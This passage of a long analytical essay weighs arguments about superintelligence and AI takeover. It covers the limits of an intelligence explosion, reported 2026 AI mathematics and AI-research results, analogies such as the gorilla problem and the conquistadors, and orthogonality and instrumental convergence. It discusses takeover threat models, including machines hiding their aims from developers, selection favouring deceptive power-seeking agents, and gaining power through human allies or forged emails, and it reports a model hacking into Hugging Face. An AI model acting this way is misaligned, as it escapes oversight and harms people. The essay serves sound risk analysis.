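Whether such a loop explodes depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose, for illustration, that each generation of AI is twice as capable as the last and does research twice as fast, and that the first doubling takes twelve months. If every doubling requires the same amount of research, the second will take six months and the third will take three, but if each requires twice as much research as the one before, every doubling will take twelve months.

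| Work needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | First three doublings, in months | Time for ten doublings (a 1,024-fold gain) |
|---|---|---|
| The same | 12, 6, 3 | 2 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 12, 9, 6.75 | 3.8 years |
| Twice as much | 12, 12, 12 | 10 years |
| Three times as much | 12, 18, 27 | 113 years |

Progress can accelerate even as each step gets harder, if the researchers' speed grows faster than the difficulty. A modest increase in difficulty can turn rapid acceleration into very slow progress.

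In Bostrom's best-known model, which resembles the top row, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. These figures fit an equation in which AI does half of the research at the start and no doubling takes more work than the one before.

### Thorstad's case against an explosion

*Against the singularity hypothesis* gives five reasons to doubt growth of this kind. Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof lies with those who predict it. They claim that growth will stay exponential or faster until machines exceed people as people exceed mice. This is an extraordinary claim, and showing that physics permits it is not enough. Rapid growth usually levels off. For example, a famous 1960 model fitted an accelerating curve closely to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026.

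This objection is stronger against an intelligence explosion than against step 2. Thorstad points out that if intelligence doubled every two years, a thousandfold gain would take twenty years, which is too slow for most accounts of an explosion. But a machine that far beyond people would still be a superintelligence, and twenty years is not long for anyone deciding about AI research today.

Thorstad argues that good ideas become harder to find. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research (adjusted for inflation) produced more than forty approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s, it produced less than one. Between 1971 and 2014, chip makers kept doubling the capacity of their chips about every two years, but research productivity fell eighteenfold, so they needed enormous increases in labour and money to keep up that pace. He thinks AI systems doing research would meet the same difficulty,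 because it comes from the problems themselves, regardless of who works on them.

The chip figures, however, show that such a decline can be gentle. If the effort per doubling rose eighteenfold over 21 or 22 doublings, each doubling took only about 14% more effort than the one before, which falls between the top two rows of the table. If the researchers had become twice as fast with every doubling, progress would have accelerated sharply.

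Thorstad objects that making researchers faster does not make everything else faster, so bottlenecks would limit overall progress. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but cannot speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process becomes at most ten times faster. The reply is that researchers notice bottlenecks and work on them. But that work takes time, which makes an intelligence explosion within days or weeks much less plausible.

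Physical resources are one such bottleneck, which Thorstad treats separately. New chips require factories, and data centres require power stations. Better software can extract more from existing hardware, as defenders of an intelligence explosion point out, but researchers also need hardware to test that software.

Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence seems to grow more slowly than its inputs. In chess and weather forecasting, for instance, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance. This evidence is hard to interpret because the rate of growth depends on the scale used to measure performance. A gain of 400 points in the standard chess rating multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. Intelligence has no natural unit that would determine which scale to use.

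Thorstad objects that Chalmers and Bostrom defend the possibility of fast growth without showing that it would last. Chalmers gives little evidence for the proportionality thesis, and lists diminishing returns among the things that could defeat it. Bostrom gives reasons why a system near the human level might improve quickly, for example by reading everything on the internet or moving to more hardware, but reading the internet would give only a one-time gain. Thorstad is right that neither shows an intelligence explosion would happen. But superintelligence could still arrive more slowly, so his argument is less reassuring than his title implies for anyone who cares more about whether it arrives than how fast.

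### Is there a single thing to exceed?

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, thinks the phrase "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, on his blog The Technium, he argues that intelligence has many dimensions, so nobody can rank a parrot, a dolphin, a horse and an octopus from least to most intelligent. A squirrel, for example, can remember where it buried several thousand acorns, which no human could. Since engineers cannot optimise everything at once, Kelly expects a great variety of artificial minds, each better than people at some kinds of thinking and worse at others. He also asks what evidence there is that human intelligence is not already the maximum.

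Even if intelligence has many dimensions, one mind can exceed another on most of those that matter. Trade-offs between abilities are also most severe when resources are fixed. A modern phone is a better camera, calculator and map than the separate devices of 1990 because engineers had far more computing power to use for all of them. Chalmers has a version of his argument that doesn't rely on general intelligence. It requires only some capacity that helps a system build others with more of that capacity, and that brings other useful abilities with it. Skill at AI research is an obvious candidate.

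Kelly also wrote that he could find no evidence that the abilities of AI systems, as opposed to the resources that go into them, were growing exponentially. There is now some evidence of this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, reports that the length of the software tasks Claude models could complete, measured by how long they take people, rose from about four minutes in March 2024 to an hour and a half a year later and twelve hours a year after that. This measures only one kind of work, and the resources going into AI also grew rapidly.

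His criticism of what he calls "thinkism" has held up better. No amount of thought will reveal how human cells age without experiments on cells, and cells grow at their own pace. A superintelligence could choose better experiments and run more of them at once, but it would still have to wait for the results. This limits how quickly such a machine could transform the world, but it is no reason to think that building one is impossible.

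The AI researcher François Chollet made a related case in a 2017 essay, *The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion*. In his view, a mind is intelligent only in relation to a body, an environment and a culture. People with exceptionally high IQs rarely achieve exceptional things, and a person who grew up without human company would achieve very little. Most of what looks like individual intelligence, he argues, resides in civilisation's books, tools and institutions. A brain in isolation could not design a better brain, just as a gifted hunter-gatherer could not design a computer. He accepts that civilisation improves itself, but argues that science needs exponentially growing effort to keep progressing at a roughly steady pace.

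Culture cannot be the whole explanation, though. Chimpanzees raised in human homes did not learn to speak, so differences between brains matter a great deal. AI systems can also draw on culture. They learn from much of what civilisation has written and use its software, and thousands of copies can work together. If Chollet is right that groups with good tools do the real thinking, his argument supports the possibility of a collective superintelligence.

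### Universal explainers and hard limits

The physicist David Deutsch objects to the idea of a qualitatively better mind. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are universal explainers, meaning that they could in principle explain anything that any other being could. He compares them to universal computers, since an old desktop can run any program a supercomputer can if it has enough memory and time. On this view, no alien or machine could understand something that people could never understand. Such a being could only think faster and remember more, and people could use technology to gain the same advantages.

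Even if Deutsch is right that people could understand any explanation given enough time and memory, differences in speed and memory would still be decisive in practice. Nobody forecasts tomorrow's weather on an old desktop that would finish next century. Likewise, being able to follow an explanation in ten thousand years would not protect people from a machine that acts on it today. Deutsch's argument may refute what Bostrom calls quality superintelligence, but it does not refute his other two forms, speed and collective superintelligence. People might be able to upgrade themselves in time, but at present machines are improving much faster than brains.

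Mathematics and physics also set limits that no intelligence can overcome. No program can decide, for every possible program, whether that program will eventually stop. For many practical problems, such as finding the best timetable, every known method that always succeeds takes time that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. Chaotic systems are hard to predict because small errors grow quickly. If the errors in a weather forecast double every two days, measuring the atmosphere a thousand times more precisely extends the forecast by only about twenty days. A superintelligence would therefore not be omniscient, and stories in which it foresees every human move years ahead are implausible.

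The limits on computation and prediction also apply to people, and nobody has shown that people are close to them. A good timetable is usually enough for practical work, even if it isn't perfect. In a contest, a machine would only need to predict the future better than its opponents do.

### Mathematics in 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers, dates from 1859 and had become the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), after dozens of people had compiled the code and several independent programs had checked it.

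Few people expected this so soon. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* notes that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently suggested 2050 for an AI-assisted proof. Expert forecasters had given a 10% chance that any further Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year. Alpöge did more than pose the question. In his announcement, reproduced in thezvi's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, he says he steered the work towards a promising combination of two ideas in a simpler setting, after which Claude "far outpaced" him.

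OpenAI had already released results on 372 open problems on 6 October. They included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximations is as hard as solving a notoriously difficult class of problems exactly. Dana Moshkovitz, who is married to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) reports that her first reactions were that the paper was horribly written and that it relied on a completely new and bizarre code, which she called "alien craziness". Her description is some evidence of quality as well as speed, since a faster version of the existing experts would presumably have used more familiar ideas.

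In November OpenAI followed with a proof about multiplying matrices, the grids of numbers that AI systems multiply constantly. The schoolbook method needs about n^3 operations for two n-by-n grids. Volker Strassen lowered the exponent to about 2.81 in 1969, and by 2024 others had reached 2.371. Many researchers hoped to approach 2. OpenAI's 111-page paper puts the lowest possible exponent at 9/4, as Maier (2026) describes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*. The Russian technology site iXBT explains the strategy in *OpenAI заявила, что нашла математический предел скорости умножения матриц* (2026). A method with a lower exponent would make checking several lists for repeated entries easier than mathematicians already knew it could be. The version of the proof that a computer has checked in Lean covers methods that use no division. The result is an impressive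 feat of machine intelligence, but it also means that no future AI will find a method of that kind with a lower exponent.

*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI posed 4,000 problems to its model, which means it got results on about 9% of them. Of those results, 63% are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. Each took roughly three hours of ordinary computing on average. OpenAI did not say which problems the model failed on, as *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) notes. Outsiders could have learned much about the model's weaknesses from that list.

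In mid-2025, AI won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put it level with the best secondary-school students. In the few months before December 2026, AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, solved dozens of open problems. Of the 372 results that Leech and colleagues counted, most were general proofs and only 78 were counterexamples, which a machine can sometimes find just by searching. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, an analyst writing as djbinder (2026) considers the leading systems superhuman at solving open problems in mathematics.

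Kelly asked why human intelligence could not be the maximum. We now know it is not the maximum for solving open problems in mathematics. But mathematics suits machines unusually well, because a computer can check proofs, which lets a model practise at great scale with reliable feedback. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* contrasts deductive fields like mathematics with physics, where experiment decides between theories that are equally consistent on paper. *Understanding AI* raises the possibility that models will solve the hardest problems in mathematics and still struggle to plan a wedding.

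### AI research by AI systems

Good's loop, in which machines design better machines, requires AI systems to be good at AI research. Much of that research consists of writing code and running experiments with measurable results, but choosing which experiments are worth running takes judgment that is harder to measure.

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company merged, up from a low single-digit share before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with AI as without it.

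Anthropic tests each new model on how much it can speed up a program that trains a small AI system. Claude Opus 4 made the program about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. In another experiment, AI agents investigated how a weaker model could supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers spent about a week on the problem and closed 23% of the gap between the worst and best results they could expect. The agents closed 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000. However, people had chosen the problem and the scoring method, and the agents' solution did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

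There are good reasons to discount some of these figures. A company's reports of its own rapid progress can attract investors, and Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement*, notes that Anthropic was preparing to go public when it published them. Anthropic concedes that lines of code almost certainly overstate productivity gains. People are also poor judges of their own speed. In a 2025 trial by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, experienced programmers believed that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial is a good reason not to rely on the staff poll.

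To test models' research judgement, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked models to suggest a better next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the work had turned out, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. Deciding what to work on is still largely a human skill, and it could become the bottleneck that Thorstad describes. Code review is already a bottleneck, because Claude writes code faster than people can read it.

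If people spent 5% of the total research effort on choosing directions and AI did everything else instantly, research could go at most twenty times faster. That would be a dramatic acceleration even without fully autonomous AI research, although shortages of computing power would probably keep the speedup well below twenty. Anthropic thinks efficiency gains will most likely keep compounding while people still set the direction. It considers a stall unlikely and says full recursive self-improvement is possible but not inevitable.

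### Superior in some fields or in all

AI systems now outperform the best people in parts of mathematics and programming. They are not yet superintelligent, because that would mean outperforming them in virtually every cognitive task that matters. But machines could become dangerous before they reach that threshold, just as an army can defeat a country whose people are better at nearly everything except war.

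Computer security is a current example. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks. People used it to get the flaws fixed, but an attacker with the same ability could do enormous damage even without being capable in other areas.

Machines that surpass humans in only a few areas may also come to surpass them in others. After the Riemann proof, Yudkowsky argued that the methods behind it should work for anything one can definitely test, including making AI better at making AI. He may be too confident, since a researcher's judgement is hard to test. But if he is right, a system that excelled only at AI research could produce successors that excelled at much else. The weaknesses of today's models are therefore reassuring only if a machine would need the missing abilities to gain power and further AI research is unlikely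 to supply them.

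## Does human dominance over other animals show what superintelligence would do to us?

Step 3 of the argument is that machines far more capable than people could gain power over us. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) takes power to mean the ability to achieve one's objectives regardless of what others want or do. Machines have never had that kind of power over humanity, so defenders of step 3 usually cite cases in which a more capable party met a less capable one.

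### Gorillas, ants and conquistadors

Russell's "gorilla problem" is whether humans can keep their supremacy and autonomy once machines are substantially more intelligent than they are. The human and gorilla lines separated about 10 million years ago, and the NZ Herald quotes him as saying that gorillas now have "essentially no future beyond that which we deign to allow". In *If We Succeed*, he adds that people would have to retain power over more intelligent machines forever.

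In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo presents the "second species" argument. Ngo argues that people control the world because their intelligence lets them coordinate complex societies and use advanced technology. If AI systems become better at these tasks and have goals that lead them to disobey people, humanity might become only the second most powerful "species" on Earth. He divides the argument into four claims: people will build superintelligent AIs, these AIs will be autonomous agents with large-scale goals, their goals will conflict with human ones, and they will gain control of humanity's future. He says only that there is a significant chance that all four will come true without a concerted effort to prevent it, and he argues for the claims about goals separately.

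In 2015 Stephen Hawking compared humans facing a superintelligence to ants facing an engineer who floods their anthill to build a hydroelectric dam. The engineer need not hate ants to do this. The comparison is meant to show that a powerful party can do great harm through indifference.

In a 2020 essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later founded the AI Futures Project, discussed the conquests of Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque. Their small European expeditions took over large parts of the world within a few years, although the people they conquered were just as intelligent. Kokotajlo inferred that AI systems might not need an overwhelming advantage to do the same.

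### Testing the gorilla comparison

Anyone can find a historical case that ends the way they want. Three questions help to sort the useful ones from the rest:

1. What do we know about the original case?
2. Which of its features does the new case share?
3. Did those shared features cause the outcome?

Hunting, farming, logging and disease have reduced gorilla numbers, and gorillas could do nothing about the part humans caused. But mountain gorillas have recovered from a few hundred in the 1980s to more than a thousand, because people decided to protect them. Both the decline and the recovery depended largely on human choices, so gorillas have lost control in exactly Russell's sense, but this has not always led to harm.

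The resemblance to AI is only partial. Like humans, a superintelligence would be the more intelligent party, and it would use land, energy or materials if its goals required them. But gorillas did not foresee the rise of humans, could not discuss the danger or agree on a response, and had no influence over what humans became. The Taipei Times (2024) notes that gorillas' ancestors gave rise to the human line by pure chance, whereas people are building AI on purpose. People also own the data centres and power stations, and could switch them off.

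To the point that people could switch an AI off, Bostrom replies, in a passage quoted in AI Impacts' *Second species argument for AI x-risk*, that humans have an off switch too, since anyone can strangle them, and that chimpanzees had reason to use it. They failed because humans anticipate threats and plan around them, which a superintelligence would do better. This is a good reason not to rely on the switch as a last resort, but a weaker reason to think people could not use it early, on a system that cannot yet outplan them.

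Greater intelligence does not generally bring dominance among animals. AI Impacts gives the example of elephants, which are much more intelligent than moths but have not dominated them in any obvious way. Chimpanzees are among the most intelligent animals and are endangered. Human dominance must therefore come from something more specific than greater intelligence, and the strength of the comparison with AI depends on how well we can explain what that was.

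### Brains or culture?

In *Chimps, Humans, and AI* (2020), the philosopher Magnus Vinding argues that people who use the comparison misunderstand why humans dominate other animals. Individual humans do not beat chimpanzees at everything, since chimpanzees have better working memory and can apparently win some video games that involve mazes. But humans can learn language, are strongly inclined to learn from one another, and cooperate well within their groups. Over thousands of years, these traits let them develop science and build technology that each generation improves. Vinding calls these steps from zero to one, which can happen only once, so a machine could improve physics but couldn't repeat the step from having no physics to having some.

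The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and his colleagues have provided much of the evidence for this view. Some of it comes from *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, in which Herrmann, Call and colleagues gave a large set of cognitive tests to chimpanzees, orangutans and children aged two and a half. According to CIFAR, a Canadian research organisation, the apes did almost as well as the children at spatial reasoning, tool use, cause and effect, and estimating quantities. Henrich says humans excel most at social learning.

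*The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes Sir John Franklin's expedition, which set out in 1845 with two ships, a large library and food for three years. Ice trapped the ships at King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, and everyone eventually died. The Netsilik, an Inuit people, had lived there for almost a thousand years, and their name for the main harbour means "lots of fat". In 1903 the Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen came to the same island, learned from the Netsilik how to make skin clothing and hunt seals, and survived two winters.

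Whole communities can lose such knowledge. In the 1820s an epidemic killed the older members of a group of Polar Inuit in northwest Greenland. The survivors remembered kayaks, fish spears and bows, but did not know how to make them. They went without these tools for about forty years, and their numbers fell. Then Inuit from Baffin Island arrived and showed them how to make them.

These cases are strong evidence that a brilliant individual with no access to the right culture is nearly helpless, but they don't show that differences in intelligence are unimportant, because Franklin's men and the Netsilik had the same kind of brain. Learning what brains contribute requires keeping the culture the same and varying the brain, as with the chimpanzees that grew up in human homes without learning to speak. Boyd and colleagues think the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee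 at planning and causal reasoning, but they argue that this isn't enough to explain human success.

Unlike Franklin's men, who lacked the Netsilik's knowledge of how to survive in the Arctic, AI systems can learn from human writing, including what anthropologists wrote about the Netsilik, and copies of a system can share what they learn. If humans became dominant by accumulating and sharing knowledge, machines that do both faster are a greater concern than a single machine with a very high IQ.

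The case of the Polar Inuit does suggest a limit, though. Mines, chip factories and power stations depend on skills that workers have never fully written down, and on equipment that someone must repair. AI systems that lost their human workforce too soon might be unable to run a chip factory even if they knew all about how one works. Until robots can do this work, a machine that planned ahead would have a reason to keep people alive and working, as Butler expected, but not necessarily to leave them in charge.

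In *When Machines Improve Machines*, Vinding also quotes the software engineer Ramez Naam, who considers companies to be superhuman intelligences already. Intel uses large teams of people and computers to design better chips, which go into the computers that help design the next ones. Yet it has not taken over the world, and like every company it depends on a much larger economy. This makes it less likely that one AI system will suddenly outgrow everyone else. It is less reassuring about a slower change in which AI systems come to do most of the economy's work, because each system would then depend on an economy made up mainly of other AI systems.

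### Understanding the stronger party

Vinding also infers from the step from zero to one that people could understand any future intelligence at least in part. Chimpanzees cannot understand human politics at all, but people have physics, economics and game theory, which he says would apply to any such intelligence. He cites Robin Hanson's similar reply to the idea that machines will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to goldfish. Hanson says goldfish do not understand people because they seem to lack the capacity for abstract thought, which people have.

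Vinding uses chess ratings to argue that the range of human ability is wide and that less room remains above it than many suppose. An early beginner has a rating of around 300, the best human rating ever is 2,882, and one estimate for the best possible machine is around 3,600. The gap between beginner and champion is therefore more than three times the gap between champion and perfect play. But he also notes that a player rated 700 points below an opponent can expect to score only about 1.5%. The best player in history would therefore lose almost every game against a perfect machine. That player would understand the rules completely and might be able to explain each defeat afterwards, but the score matters more for step 3 than the understanding does.

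The colonial cases support the same conclusion, since both sides had language, cities, armies and long traditions of statecraft. Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. The Spanish advantage came from steel, horses and experience of earlier conquests in the Caribbean rather than greater intelligence. Smallpox also killed a large part of the population, and tens of thousands of local people who resented Aztec rule fought on the Spanish side. The conquest shows that people who understand their opponents fairly well can still lose control to them. It also suggests how AI systems might gain power without much force of their own, through human allies who expect to profit.

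We can't infer a success rate from these cases, because the famous conquests are the ones that worked. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida with about 300 men, and only four survivors reached Mexico City.

### Cats, emus and a clever roommate

The programmer Maciej Cegłowski gives everyday examples of the more intelligent party failing to get its way. In *Superintelligence*, a 2016 talk published on Idle Words, he imagines Stephen Hawking trying to get a cat into a carrier. However much Hawking knows about cats, he can't talk an unwilling one into the box. Cegłowski chose Hawking, who was paralysed, because an AI would also start without a body and would have to persuade people to act for it. Even Einstein, who was able-bodied, would have to use force, and the cat might resist him quite well.

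Cats are a poor stand-in for people here. Unlike cats, people respond to payment, threats of lawsuits and forged emails from their employers, so a machine that could only talk would have far more influence over them than Hawking had over a cat. Cat owners also tend to get their way in the long run, since they decide where the cat lives, what it eats and whether it can have kittens.

AI systems can also act without a body. They now write and run programs, use websites and operate other software. Gardels, in *AI Has Already Entered The ‘Loss Of Control’ Transition*, reports that in 2026 an OpenAI model used its own reasoning to hack into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Breaking into one company is still far from ruling people.

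Cegłowski's other animal example is the Australian army's campaign against emus in the 1930s. The birds scattered, the machine guns were of little use, and the soldiers gave up. He leaves out that the authorities then paid a bounty instead, which hunters claimed for more than 57,000 emus in six months of 1934. The more intelligent side failed at first and then changed its method. Still, the emus survived as a species, and a machine's first failure might give people the warning they need, unless its next attempt succeeded.

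Cegłowski also describes a roommate, the smartest person he had ever met, who spent his days smoking and playing *World of Warcraft*. The example is a fair objection to the assumption that an intelligent machine must be ambitious, and comparisons with gorillas do not answer it. It does not bear on whether intelligence can bring power, because the roommate did not want any.

Vinding raises the same doubt about ability, writing that even if everyone woke up tomorrow with an IQ of 200, cars would drive just as fast and power stations would produce no more energy. He is right that thinking does not instantly change the physical world. But power over others is relative, and a machine that gained control of the existing power stations would not need better ones to have power over us.

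### Breeding machines

People choose which AI systems to build, release and delete. Gorillas never had this power over humans, and it may be the most important difference between the two cases. Whether this power protects people depends on which traits those choices favour.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argued in 2023 that natural selection among AI systems would favour the wrong traits. Natural selection occurs when individuals vary, some survive and reproduce more than others, and offspring inherit the traits responsible. AI systems meet all three conditions, since there are many of them, some are more successful, and developers copy features of the successful ones. Natural selection tends to produce selfish creatures, so Hendrycks expects it to produce selfish AI. He argues that companies and governments will adopt the most effective agents to beat their rivals,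 that those agents will tend to deceive and seek power, and that people will hand them more and more decisions.

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dogs also meet the conditions, yet breeders made many kinds of dog docile by selecting for obedience and killing or refusing to breed the ones that bit people. Biologists call a population domesticated if people control its reproduction. By that standard, today's AI systems are domesticated, because GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and copying itself with slight changes.

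On this account, animals are selfish because of blind selection, in which whatever survives and reproduces spreads. The more deliberate the selection, the less it favours selfishness. AI development is far from blind selection. Engineers make large planned changes and borrow ideas from rival companies, so there are no separate lineages in which selfishness could slowly build up. Boudry and Friederich do not claim that domestication ensures safety, since people have bred fighting dogs and an army could select AI systems for killing.

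A clever system might work out what its developers were selecting for and hide its real aims. Boudry and Friederich reply that a system must already be selfish to want to do this, so deception cannot explain where the selfishness came from. That is a fair answer to Hendrycks, but it offers limited reassurance because they expressly set aside Bostrom's instrumental convergence, which would lead machines to seek power without any natural selection. The comparison with dogs is also weakest here, because a breeder can usually tell when a dog bites, and dogs do not understand breeding programmes well enough to hide their aggression from breeders.

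Hendrycks's stronger point is that competitive pressure may leave developers without the freedom to select for safety. Boudry and Friederich answer that aviation and nuclear power both became much safer as competitive industries. Airlines that neglect safety lose customers. The 1988 Lockerbie bombing, for example, exposed serious security failures at Pan Am and contributed to its bankruptcy. Boudry and Friederich attribute these improvements to consumer demand for safety, strict regulation and liability law, but accept that AI is harder to regulate because it has so many uses and its workings are so opaque.

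Aviation is also a favourable example for a reason they do not discuss, which is that passengers are on the plane and so have every reason to pay for safety. An AI company's customer gets all the benefit of a more powerful model but bears only a tiny share of any risk to humanity, so customer demand will do much less to reduce that risk. Developers' statements suggest that competition does restrict their choices. Gardels quotes Russell as saying that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind both said in 2026 that they wanted to stop, but would do so only if everyone else did.

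Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks that selection could make AI systems selfish and dangerous if they "go feral", copying themselves without human supervision and competing for computing power and money. But they doubt this would last, since superintelligent machines would probably plan their own development. The machines would then no longer be subject to blind selection, but people still would not regain control of them.

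On balance, domestication is a good reason to reject the idea that AI must turn out selfish because animals did, but not to reject step 3. Unlike gorillas, people could hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back, and so lose control even to machines with no selfish drives.

### Power without a motive

Humans have power over gorillas, dogs and ants, but treat them very differently. They protect some gorillas and destroy the forests of others, feed dogs, and mostly ignore ants. There are about 20 quadrillion ants, and they do very well except where someone wants to build. These differences in treatment depend on what people want and what each animal is worth to them, and the difference in intelligence doesn't explain them.

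Katja Grace, who wrote most of the AI Impacts page, discussed in a 2023 essay why people do not trade with ants. Ants could do useful work, such as cleaning narrow pipes or finding leaks, and people would gladly give them sugar in return, but nobody can explain the job to them. People and AI systems can talk to each other, so a superintelligence might do better by bargaining with people than by fighting them. However, trade would not give people back control, and it would last only as long as they had something to offer.

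The comparisons therefore support the limited claim that a more capable party can take control of a weaker party's future, even without meaning to, and that the weaker party may be unable to prevent this even if it understands what is happening. This makes step 3 plausible for machines that are superior in the relevant ways, including cooperation and access to resources as well as reasoning.

Human dominance over other animals is almost no help in estimating how likely a superintelligence would be to harm us, because only one species has ever come to dominate the planet and a single case does not yield a frequency. People cleared gorillas' forests because they wanted food, timber and money, for reasons rooted in human evolution and human economies. A machine would need goals that gave it a comparable reason to act against people, and the fate of the gorillas is no evidence that it would have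 them.

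## Does danger follow from the fact that a machine could have any goal?

Step 4 of the argument is that machines with power over people could use that power to harm them. Bostrom's case for this step combines the orthogonality thesis, which is about the goals a machine could have, with instrumental convergence, which is about the means it would choose.

### Bostrom's two theses

The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning one that an agent pursues for its own sake. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. One of Bostrom's examples is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. He allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system could not have a very complex goal, and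 a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom argues that a sufficiently intelligent machine would not necessarily be good, because it could be superb at planning and still lack whatever else it takes to understand morality or be moved by it. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit considered this preference irrational, but the man could still be excellent at planning.

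Instrumental convergence is the claim that certain means would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists survival, keeping one's final goals unchanged, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. Suppose a machine has the modest goal of making 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check is worth less than the one before, but the machine has a reason to keep checking unless it has something better to do.

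Bostrom combines the two theses in the example of a machine that values only calculating the digits of pi. If orthogonality is true, we can't rule out such a machine on the ground that it would be too intelligent to have such a silly goal. If instrumental convergence is also true, the goal is dangerous, because more matter and energy would let the machine calculate more digits, and people are made of matter and might also try to switch it off. The machine would cooperate with people only until it expected to calculate more digits by destroying them. By step 3, it would have the power to do so, and Bostrom concludes that existential catastrophe is a plausible default outcome.

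### From possible harm to probable harm

In a footnote, Bostrom explains that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of goals and intelligence are logically possible. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on his later book, also stresses that Bostrom seems to suppose only that programmers could give a machine stable and overriding final goals. The thesis therefore implies nothing about how often harmful goals would arise. It also allows for a superintelligence that cares only about human welfare. Similarly, nearly all the strings of characters a keyboard can produce are gibberish, but most emails are readable because people choose what to type.

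To get from possible harm to probable harm, the argument needs at least one further claim. Any of these would help:

- Most of the goals a superintelligence might have are harmful, and nothing makes the harmless ones much more likely.
- The way developers train AI systems tends to produce harmful goals.
- Most goals, including ones that look harmless, are best served by means that harm people.

Bostrom relies mainly on the claim about means, but he also thinks a machine that values only the digits of pi would probably be technically easier to build than one that values human welfare. That was plausible in 2012 for goals that a programmer writes by hand, since a few lines of code can define pi and nobody knows how to define welfare. It is less plausible for systems that learn from human writing, since a developer might find it hard to train a chatbot to care only about pi.

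Yudkowsky and his colleague Nate Soares defend the claim about training. According to *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critical response to them, they believe that methods like today's would produce machines with preferences very different from human ones, and that such machines would kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing those preferences. The critics object that Yudkowsky and Soares support this with an analogy to evolution and offer no theory that data could refute. If the claim is true, though, it establishes the danger, which orthogonality alone can't do.

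### Two meanings of "intelligence"

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a different fault in the argument. They reconstruct it roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Intelligence at any level can go with any goal.
3. Superintelligent AI is therefore an existential risk.

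They think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, which would make the argument invalid. The premise about control concerns general intelligence, which is human intelligence in greater quantity and includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The premise about goals concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal that somebody has supplied.

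The argument would be valid if both premises referred to general intelligence, but Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis is false in that sense. People reflect on their goals, revise them for ethical reasons and act on the revised goals. A person brought up to value only paperclips could come to see this as a mistake, so a machine that outperforms people at nearly everything should be able to as well.

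The argument is also valid if both premises use instrumental intelligence, but Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine with only this kind of intelligence would escape human control. AlphaGo, a program that plays Go better than any human, threatens nobody because it has no information about the world outside the board. Stephen Omohundro, an AI researcher who wrote about these drives before Bostrom, imagined a chess computer that realises it would play better with more computing power and a secure supply of electricity. To realise this, it has to consider more than the chessboard. Müller and Cannon compare it to an army general, who must keep reconsidering what the problem is, whereas a foot soldier only has to find ways of carrying out orders. They argue that a machine that can think like the general could also ask whether winning at chess matters.

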